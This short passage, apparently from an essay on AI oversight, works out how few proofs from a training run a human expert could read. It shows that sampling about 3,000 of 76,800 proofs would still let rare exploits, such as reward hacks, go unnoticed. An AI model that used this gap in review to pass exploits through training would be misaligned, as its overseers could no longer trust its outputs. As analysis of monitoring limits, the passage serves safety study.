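Proofs in a training run get far less attention than the bet assumes. At ten minutes each, one expert would need 12,800 hours to read 76,800 proofs. Reading a random sample of about 3,000 accepted proofs would take 500 hours and give the expert a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that makes up one in 1,000 of them, but the expert would still have to recognise it on sight. Thomas could therefore win the bet while similar exploits go unnoticed in training.
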